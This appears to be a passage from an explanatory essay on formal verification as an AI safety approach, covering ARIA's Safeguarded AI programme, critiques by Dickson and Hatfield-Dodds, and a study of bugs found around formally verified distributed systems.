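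Later that year, ARIA cancelled the machine learning strand and moved its £18 million to the tools. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the capabilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications that combined software with physical systems, and made cybersecurity the main focus. The first-round projects continue to their scheduled end.

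Nora Ammann took over as programme director in 2026, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to produce verified software, hardware and control systems. It will end in late 2027. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use.

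ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so they are not evidence that physical modelling failed. But the programme will now produce less evidence on the question. In one of the earlier projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry while building its models. Interviews are a sensible way to find variables that an outsider would miss, but the team can tell whether it found enough of them only by seeing how the models handle disruptions that no interviewee mentioned.

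The programme's theory work also leaves open whether a given model covers reality. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a plan to create languages for modelling and soundly over-approximating a wide range of domains. A good language lets an engineer write a conservative model, but someone still has to show that the model is conservative for a particular power grid or hospital. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help people audit them.

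### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, and that the physical world is too complex to turn into symbols accurately. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its software was free of certain faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 percent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

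Biology is even harder to model. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict a new virus's effect on a person is to simulate the virus and the body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain, so mapping a whole brain at the same resolution would take over a million petabytes.

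Dalrymple and colleagues make both a narrow and a broad proposal. The narrow one is a machine that cannot make certain pathogens. The broad one is an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. A commenter on Dickson's post cites the narrow proposal to object that nobody suggested simulating whole bodies. Dickson's argument is strong against the broad proposal. The narrow one needs no model of the body, but it guarantees less.

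Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, replied in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena. He added that engineers would not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they could design new ones to be easy to verify. His main concern is protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and computer chips from attack by AI. His answer is good for a chip, whose designers control most of what matters inside it, but weaker for the chip's surroundings, which nobody designed for verification.

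Another commenter in that discussion shows that the difficulty extends beyond physics to software. A programmer can prove that a program behaves as intended, but proving that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server would require a description of every such server. The model would be incomplete even though the environment consists entirely of software with exact rules.

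In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on identifying threats directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but the assumptions differ between methods. A road test exposes the car to low sun even if nobody thought to list it as a condition, though its results apply to future roads only if they resemble the tested ones. A proof can cover situations that have never occurred, but only if the model includes whatever matters in them.

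"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that if an AI system can plan well enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a dangerous plan only needs a model that is accurate for one course of action that works, while a safety proof needs a model that covers every possible course of action. People might also be unable to read the AI system's own model.

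### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Distributed systems offer a test of both positions, because engineers have built some with machine-checked proofs and other researchers have then looked for bugs in them. These systems keep data consistent across several servers, even when servers crash or messages arrive late. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, through code review and testing.

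| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A duplicated message could make a server carry out a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible software libraries, the tool could approve an incorrect program |
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

The last row supports the proponents. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, which are hard to get right. They also reviewed known bugs in mature systems without proofs and found many protocol errors. The proofs seem to have removed the faults they addressed.

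The other rows support the critics, because every bug came from a false assumption around the proof. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. If a message was lost, users of the server it was meant for could never see that update, and sometimes could not see later ones either. The designers left message loss out of the model, although network engineers have long known that it happens.

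A conservative model would have exposed this error. If Chapar's designers had modeled a network that could lose and duplicate messages, they could not have completed the proof without adding a way to handle both. Requiring over-approximation therefore protects only against kinds of failure that somebody has thought of.

The faulty assumptions were also easy to locate, since the specifications, connecting code and auxiliary tools usually came to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for these parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They based the tools on the bugs they had already found, so this figure does not predict how many new ones the tools would catch. The study covered only three research prototypes, and it concentrated on source code, so it may have missed faults elsewhere.

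The results probably understate the difficulty of testing assumptions about an open environment. Networks and disks have manuals, and a tester can make a network drop a message on demand. A household robot's proof depends on assumptions about children, pets, visitors and furniture, and a tester has no equivalent few hundred lines to search for mistaken assumptions.
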